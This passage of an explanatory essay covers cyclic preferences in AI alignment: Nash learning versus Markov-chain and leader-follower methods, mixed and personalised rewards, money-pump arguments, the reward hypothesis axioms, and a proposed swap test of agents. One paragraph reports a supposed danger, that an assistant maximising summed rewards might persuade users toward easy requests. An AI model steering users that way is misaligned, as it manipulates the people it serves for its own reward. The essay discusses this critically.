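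For the LLM judge in the lottery example, the leader writes B, because B's only defeat is 60% to 40%, while C loses 70% to 30% and A loses 80% to 20%. The follower replies to B with A, to A with C, and to C with B. A user who doesn't like an answer can keep asking for another and go around the cycle.

Pásztor and colleagues calculate that, in a balanced cycle, following each answer with one that a majority prefers to it shows a user her favourite within two attempts 67% of the time, and within three attempts 100% of the time. Repeated draws from the Nash policy give 56% and 70%. The Nash policy does worse only because it can repeat an answer. Drawing at random without repeats would also give 67% and 100%. Following the majority can even give a user a worse answer than the one she has just seen. Someone who wants a quick answer and sees A first will get C next, which is her last choice.

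In experiments with the half-billion-parameter model, the preference model rated the follower's answers above Nash-MD's 59.4% of the time and above the leader's 60.5% of the time. The leader and Nash-MD were practically tied. The follower had the advantage of seeing a draft first, but a draft alone was not enough. When the Nash-MD model revised its own answers, the new versions won only 49.3% of the time.

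Pásztor and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. But the follower's accuracy on a test of following precise instructions was 61.9%, below the original model's 67.5%. They did not train a Nash learning model of this size for comparison.

Koriyama and Liang also generate each output in response to the last, but they keep the randomness. Given a current answer x, their method draws the next answer y with probability proportional to

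π_ref(y) · e^(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. The probabilities of the answers approach a unique limit, which is the method's solution. The chain converges faster when preferences are closer to fitting a single reward.

Koriyama and Liang criticise Nash learning as pessimistic because it optimises against the strongest possible opponent, and a chatbot answering a user has no such opponent. But they prove that the two methods give nearly the same result when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. The results can be close even when that part isn't small. The table shows the results for the same LLM judge, with log odds as U, equally likely starting answers and a penalty weight of 1.

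| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with average log odds as the reward | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| Markov chain | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Nash learning | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| Nash learning without the penalty | 32% | 53% | 15% |

The penalty matters much more here than the choice between Nash learning and the Markov chain. According to Koriyama and Liang, when cycles are weak, the first round of either method gives approximately the RLHF solution, and the second includes most of the correction for cycles. A developer who can run only two rounds may therefore lose little.

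### Several rewards instead of one

If a cycle comes from disagreement between groups, a developer can try to give each group its own reward. For the blue sky panel, three equally weighted transitive rewards would reproduce every 2/3 majority. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of rewards so that their combined choices match the observed preference probabilities, without first sorting annotators into groups. No such mixture can produce the LLM judge's choices in the lottery example, so the method could not fully match them.

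The system could then show the user one answer for each reward, write a statement that all the groups could accept, or ask the user what she wants and choose the matching reward. It could also pick a reward at random, which would again be a lottery, but with probabilities based on the sizes of the groups instead of majority margins.

Pairwise comparisons often don't contain enough information to identify the groups. Suppose every comparison among three answers is split 50/50. Half of the annotators might rank A ≻ B ≻ C and half C ≻ B ≻ A, making B everyone's second choice. Or half might rank B ≻ A ≻ C and half C ≻ A ≻ B, making B the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other. To tell these populations apart, a developer would need to know which comparisons came from the same person.

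Personalisation goes further by learning a reward for each user. No single user provides enough comparisons to train a separate model, so these methods usually describe each user with a few numbers, such as the user's weights on a set of shared rewards, and estimate them from a handful of choices. For the blue sky question, this removes the conflict, because the parent can get the analogy and the physics enthusiast can get the full page. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and they cite calls to limit it.

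Personal rewards don't help when everyone must share one output, such as a public statement, or when one person's preferences are cyclic.

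## Is a cyclic preference a mistake, and can it be exploited?

If one person's preferences run in a circle, a developer has to decide whether to correct or accept them. The best-known reason to correct them is the money-pump argument, which holds that a trader could repeatedly take money from anyone with cyclic preferences.

### The money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a new professor in 1955 who could have any of three contracts:

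- A: full professor, $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor, $5,500 a year
- C: assistant professor, $6,000 a year

She prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a small loss of pay to her in each case. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She holds contract A, and a corrupt dean offers her a series of swaps at $20 each.

| Swap | Contract she now holds | Total paid |
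|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $0 |
| A for C | C | $20 |
| C for B | B | $40 |
| B for A | A | $60 |

She accepts each swap because she values the new contract at over $20 more than the one she has. After three swaps, she has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the basic idea to Frank Ramsey in 1928.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

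- She will pay something for every swap, however much she has already paid.
- The contracts and her preferences stay the same after she trades.
- She considers each offer on its own and doesn't look ahead.
- The dean can always make the next offer, and she always acts on her preference.

The second assumption fails in some apparent cycles. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over staying at home because turning it down to stay at home would be cowardly. "Home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are different outcomes for her, so her preferences contain no cycle and nobody can money-pump her. Adding the missing history removed the cycle from the reciprocal agent's choices in the same way.

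### Looking ahead

If the professor knows that exactly three offers are coming, she can avoid being exploited by working backwards. She would swap B for A at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with A after paying $60 in total. She would rather keep C after paying only $20, so she refuses the second offer. She accepts only the first offer, and pays $20 for a contract that she prefers to A.

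But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that works on people who look ahead. The professor again starts with A and knows all three offers in advance. Accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Accept |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C, through offer 3 | Accept |
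| 1. Pay $20 and keep A | A, minus $20 | B, through offer 2 | Accept |

She pays $20 at the first offer because she expects to end up with B otherwise, and she prefers A to B even at that price. Yet she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

An older money pump, published by Rabinowicz in 2000, also worked on people who look ahead, but only if they expected to keep choosing rationally even after an irrational choice. The newer pump does not need that assumption because every choice that the person's reasoning recommends ends the series. It requires only that she stays rational, and expects to, as long as she has made no irrational choice.

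The loss can also be much larger. Suppose she always prefers the next option in the cycle even if it costs one cent more. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz construct a list of offers in which looking ahead leads her to pay over $1,000,000 to keep A. The list has about 100 million offers, but she accepts the first one.

### Refusing to trade

The professor could decide at the start to refuse every offer. *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that she would then have to keep A at the last offer although she prefers C at that moment, which is irrational. If her decision changes what she prefers, she avoids exploitation only by giving up her cyclic preferences. She might instead say that she dislikes being exploited, so that "A after a pointless payment" is a worse outcome than A at the same price. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this for its own sake. If people could distinguish outcomes however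 they liked, any series of choices would count as consistent.

This reply assumes that rationality judges each choice by the options still available. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, shows how a defender of cyclic preferences could judge the whole series of choices instead. One option covers another if it is preferred to that option and to everything that option is preferred to. A covers "A minus $20", since it is the same contract at a lower price. None of A, B and C covers another. A rule against ending up with a covered option would therefore allow any of the three contracts but forbid paying to keep A. To follow this rule, the professor must sometimes refuse a swap that she would prefer to make.

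Such a rule is useful even when there is no corrupt dean to exploit the preferences. In a thought experiment by Warren Quinn, a man wears a device that can cause him pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, which he barely notices, and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. As Thoma points out, a low setting with a fair amount of money should cover the highest settings, so he would stop early if he followed the rule.

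Another rule comes from work on agents with gaps in their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as never accepting an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. This rule would also protect the professor. If she refused to pay for A, she would have to refuse B, which she likes less than A minus $20, and then C, which she likes less than B. She can foresee this, so she keeps A for free. But the rule makes her act against her preference for C over A, so Gustafsson's objection still applies.

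The philosophical dispute matters less to a developer who only wants to avoid losses. *Money-Pump Arguments* aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and explicitly does not claim that money pumps are likely. It relies on the principle that if some preferences would force an irrational choice in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. A developer could accept this principle and still think a real money pump is unlikely, or reject it and still take precautions.

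### When several values compete

Some cycles have a good reason for every step. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward reports Thoma's example of choosing between three apartments she can afford.

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | A brick wall | 30 minutes |

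She prefers B to A because B's extra space and lovely view outweigh its longer commute. She prefers C to B because C's larger size and shorter commute outweigh its poor view. She prefers A to C because A's better view and very short commute outweigh its smaller size.

The winner of each comparison is better in two of the three respects, so the cycle has the same structure as the one in the blue sky panel, with size, view and commute in place of the three groups. As in the holiday example, putting all three on a common scale would remove the cycle, but defenders of cycles deny that she must have such a scale.

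*Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) defends cyclic preferences even when values can be added up. In Baumann's example, Fred is choosing between a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 and a veal dish for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, but an extra $4 does. Baumann scores each change by its effect on taste and on cost.

| Change | Taste | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
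| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to veal | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Veal to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Each change is an improvement for Fred, so he keeps cycling through the same options. Baumann argues that Fred isn't irrational, because the cycle results from two ordinary facts: he cares about more than one thing, and small price differences matter disproportionately little to him. Baumann would still require Fred's preferences to be transitive if taste were all that mattered to him.

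The apartments are a more convincing case than the lunch because there is no simple sum to check the choices against. In the lunch example, Fred counts a $4 difference about 400 times as heavily as two $2 differences combined, although he can easily see that they are the same amount. An agent that bought things by this rule would accept a long series of small upgrades and end up with something it considers far too expensive.

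A cycle may also mean that a person hasn't made up her mind. *Irrationality and Indecision* (Sandmann, 2023) gives the example of Sophie, a student who has to choose a major. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. Nobody can money-pump her, because she chooses only once. But she can't justify any choice to herself, because whichever subject she picks, there is another she prefers.

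She might resolve this by accepting a lower standard of justification, thinking of a fourth subject, or learning that philosophy majors can take classes on quantum theory. Sandmann calls her provisionally undecided if she can resolve it in some such way, and solidly undecided if she can't. Being undecided differs from being indifferent, because if she were indifferent she could justify choosing any of the three. A reward model that gives all three options in a cycle the same reward therefore treats an undecided person as indifferent.

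Thoma's 2024 paper also gives a reason to doubt some cyclic preferences. People usually start with views about particular features, such as space and travel time, and form an overall preference only near the end of deliberation. They can make a mistake in between, so the preference may misrepresent what they care about. In that case, a developer would learn more by asking an annotator for her reasons than by asking her to make the same comparison again.

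### Moves, states and histories

The money pump argument assumes that an agent will move to any option it prefers to its current one. But an agent that has A may prefer C and have no way to get it directly. Suppose an agent ranks C ≻ A ≻ B and can reach C only by going through B. It should leave A for B, even though it prefers A to B. What an agent should do therefore depends on which moves are possible as well as on its preferences.

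Whether an agent loses by going round a cycle also depends on what counts as a state. If A, B and C include everything the agent cares about, it loses nothing by returning to A. The professor loses because she also cares about money, so she goes from "A" to "A with $60 less". An agent that plans ahead would see that this outcome is worse. But it's unclear what an agent with cyclic preferences should aim for instead, because no final state is best.

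In sequential decision models, preferences rank whole histories, which avoids confusing cyclic behavior with cyclic preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a history as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. On this view, a security robot that uses up its battery by patrolling three rooms in a circle need not have cyclic preferences. It may prefer histories with regular patrols to ones in which it stays put.

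### What a scalar reward requires

Ranking histories does not by itself rule out cycles, because an agent could prefer history A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bowling and colleagues ask when a goal is equivalent to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, meaning a single number at each step. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed that this covers everything we mean by goals, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. They prove that it holds, with a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, if and only if preferences satisfy five axioms:

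1. Completeness, for any two distributions over histories.
2. Transitivity, for any three distributions A, B and C.
3. Independence. Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
4. Continuity. If B ranks between A and C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

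The first four axioms already give every history a utility. The reward for a step is then the utility of the history with that step minus the utility without it, but calculating it may require remembering the whole history. The fifth axiom removes this need by requiring that a shared first step can weaken a preference but never create or reverse one. This fails, for example, if a robot should alternate between two doors, because the door it should prefer depends on the one it used last. Recording the last door used as part of the robot's observation solves the problem.

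A cycle breaks the second axiom, and adding memory does not fix that. A cycle can also break the third. In the blue sky panel, A beats B with 2/3 of the vote. If we replace each answer with C half the time and people compare one random draw from each mix, the mix of A and C beats the mix of B and C only about 46% of the time, so the preference reverses.

Bowling and colleagues defend transitivity in a single sentence: "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". Thoma's apartment example and Baumann's lunch example are meant to show that a coherent goal can. The theorem is still useful to someone who accepts those examples, because it identifies exactly which assumption a developer makes by using a scalar reward.

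### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aligning AI systems with preferences, even consistent ones. They reject four common assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents must maximise expected utility, that alignment with one person means satisfying her preferences, and that alignment with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

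The paper argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values that may have no common scale, and that they do so differently in different contexts. Within a narrow task, people are often willing to trade their values off against each other, so a reward function may work well there. For a general-purpose assistant, the paper instead proposes as the target the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on.

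They also see a danger in too much consistency. If an assistant earns a separate reward for each kind of request and maximises the total, it has a reason to persuade users to make easy requests. Leaving outcomes from different contexts unranked could remove this incentive, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this in at scale.

In the blue sky example, a developer who followed their proposal would ask annotators which answer a good teacher would give instead of which one they prefer. This might settle some comparisons, since a good teacher should avoid errors. But good teaching requires accuracy, brevity and warmth, and annotators who weigh these differently from pair to pair could still produce a cycle.

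### Cycles in the data, the objective and the conduct

A cycle can appear in the comparisons a developer collects, in the objective that training maximises, or in the trained system's behaviour. A cycle in one need not appear in the others.

Any scalar reward ranks the answers to a prompt, so a policy trained on it has an acyclic objective even if the annotators' choices are cyclic. Liu and colleagues assume that no individual has cyclic preferences, because otherwise a system could not be aligned even with one person. That is true if alignment means giving an answer that no other answer beats in that person's preferences. A system could still meet a weaker aim, such as never giving an answer that another one covers. A developer who wants to keep the cycle in the objective needs something other than a scalar reward, such as a general preference model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* explains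 that these models can represent cycles.

An agent with an acyclic objective can still make cyclic choices. Suppose a developer trains an agent to choose apartments, and annotators reward the choices that Thoma would make.

| Prompt | Reward for the first option | Reward for the second option |
|---|---|---|
| B or A? | 1 | 0 |
| C or B? | 1 | 0 |
| A or C? | 1 | 0 |

The rewards for each prompt rank its two possible replies without contradiction, but an agent that always earns the highest reward will choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. The reward ranks replies to each prompt and need not rank the apartments themselves. An agent's choices can also be cyclic when the data is not, for example because of a bias towards whichever option comes first.

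Bowling and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns the goals people express, and that people may pursue consistent goals inconsistently. For the same reason, cycles in a model's choices don't show that its training objective was cyclic. The few violations of transitivity that Song and colleagues found among Llama models were all in fine-tuned versions, but this doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning caused them.

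Money pumps exploit what an agent does, so a developer should look for the risk in the system's behavior. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that people who delegate financial decisions to a model also let its preferences guide those decisions. An AI agent may be easier to exploit than a person if it handles each offer in a new conversation with no record of earlier trades, because it then cannot look ahead or stick to a plan.

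A developer could test for this by giving an agent a budget, offering it a series of paid swaps, and checking whether it ever pays to end up with what it already had. The test should include both the dean's offers and the version that works on agents that look ahead. If the agent fails, the developer could limit the damage without first making its preferences consistent. A separate program could record the agent's trades and block any that would return it to an earlier holding with less money.
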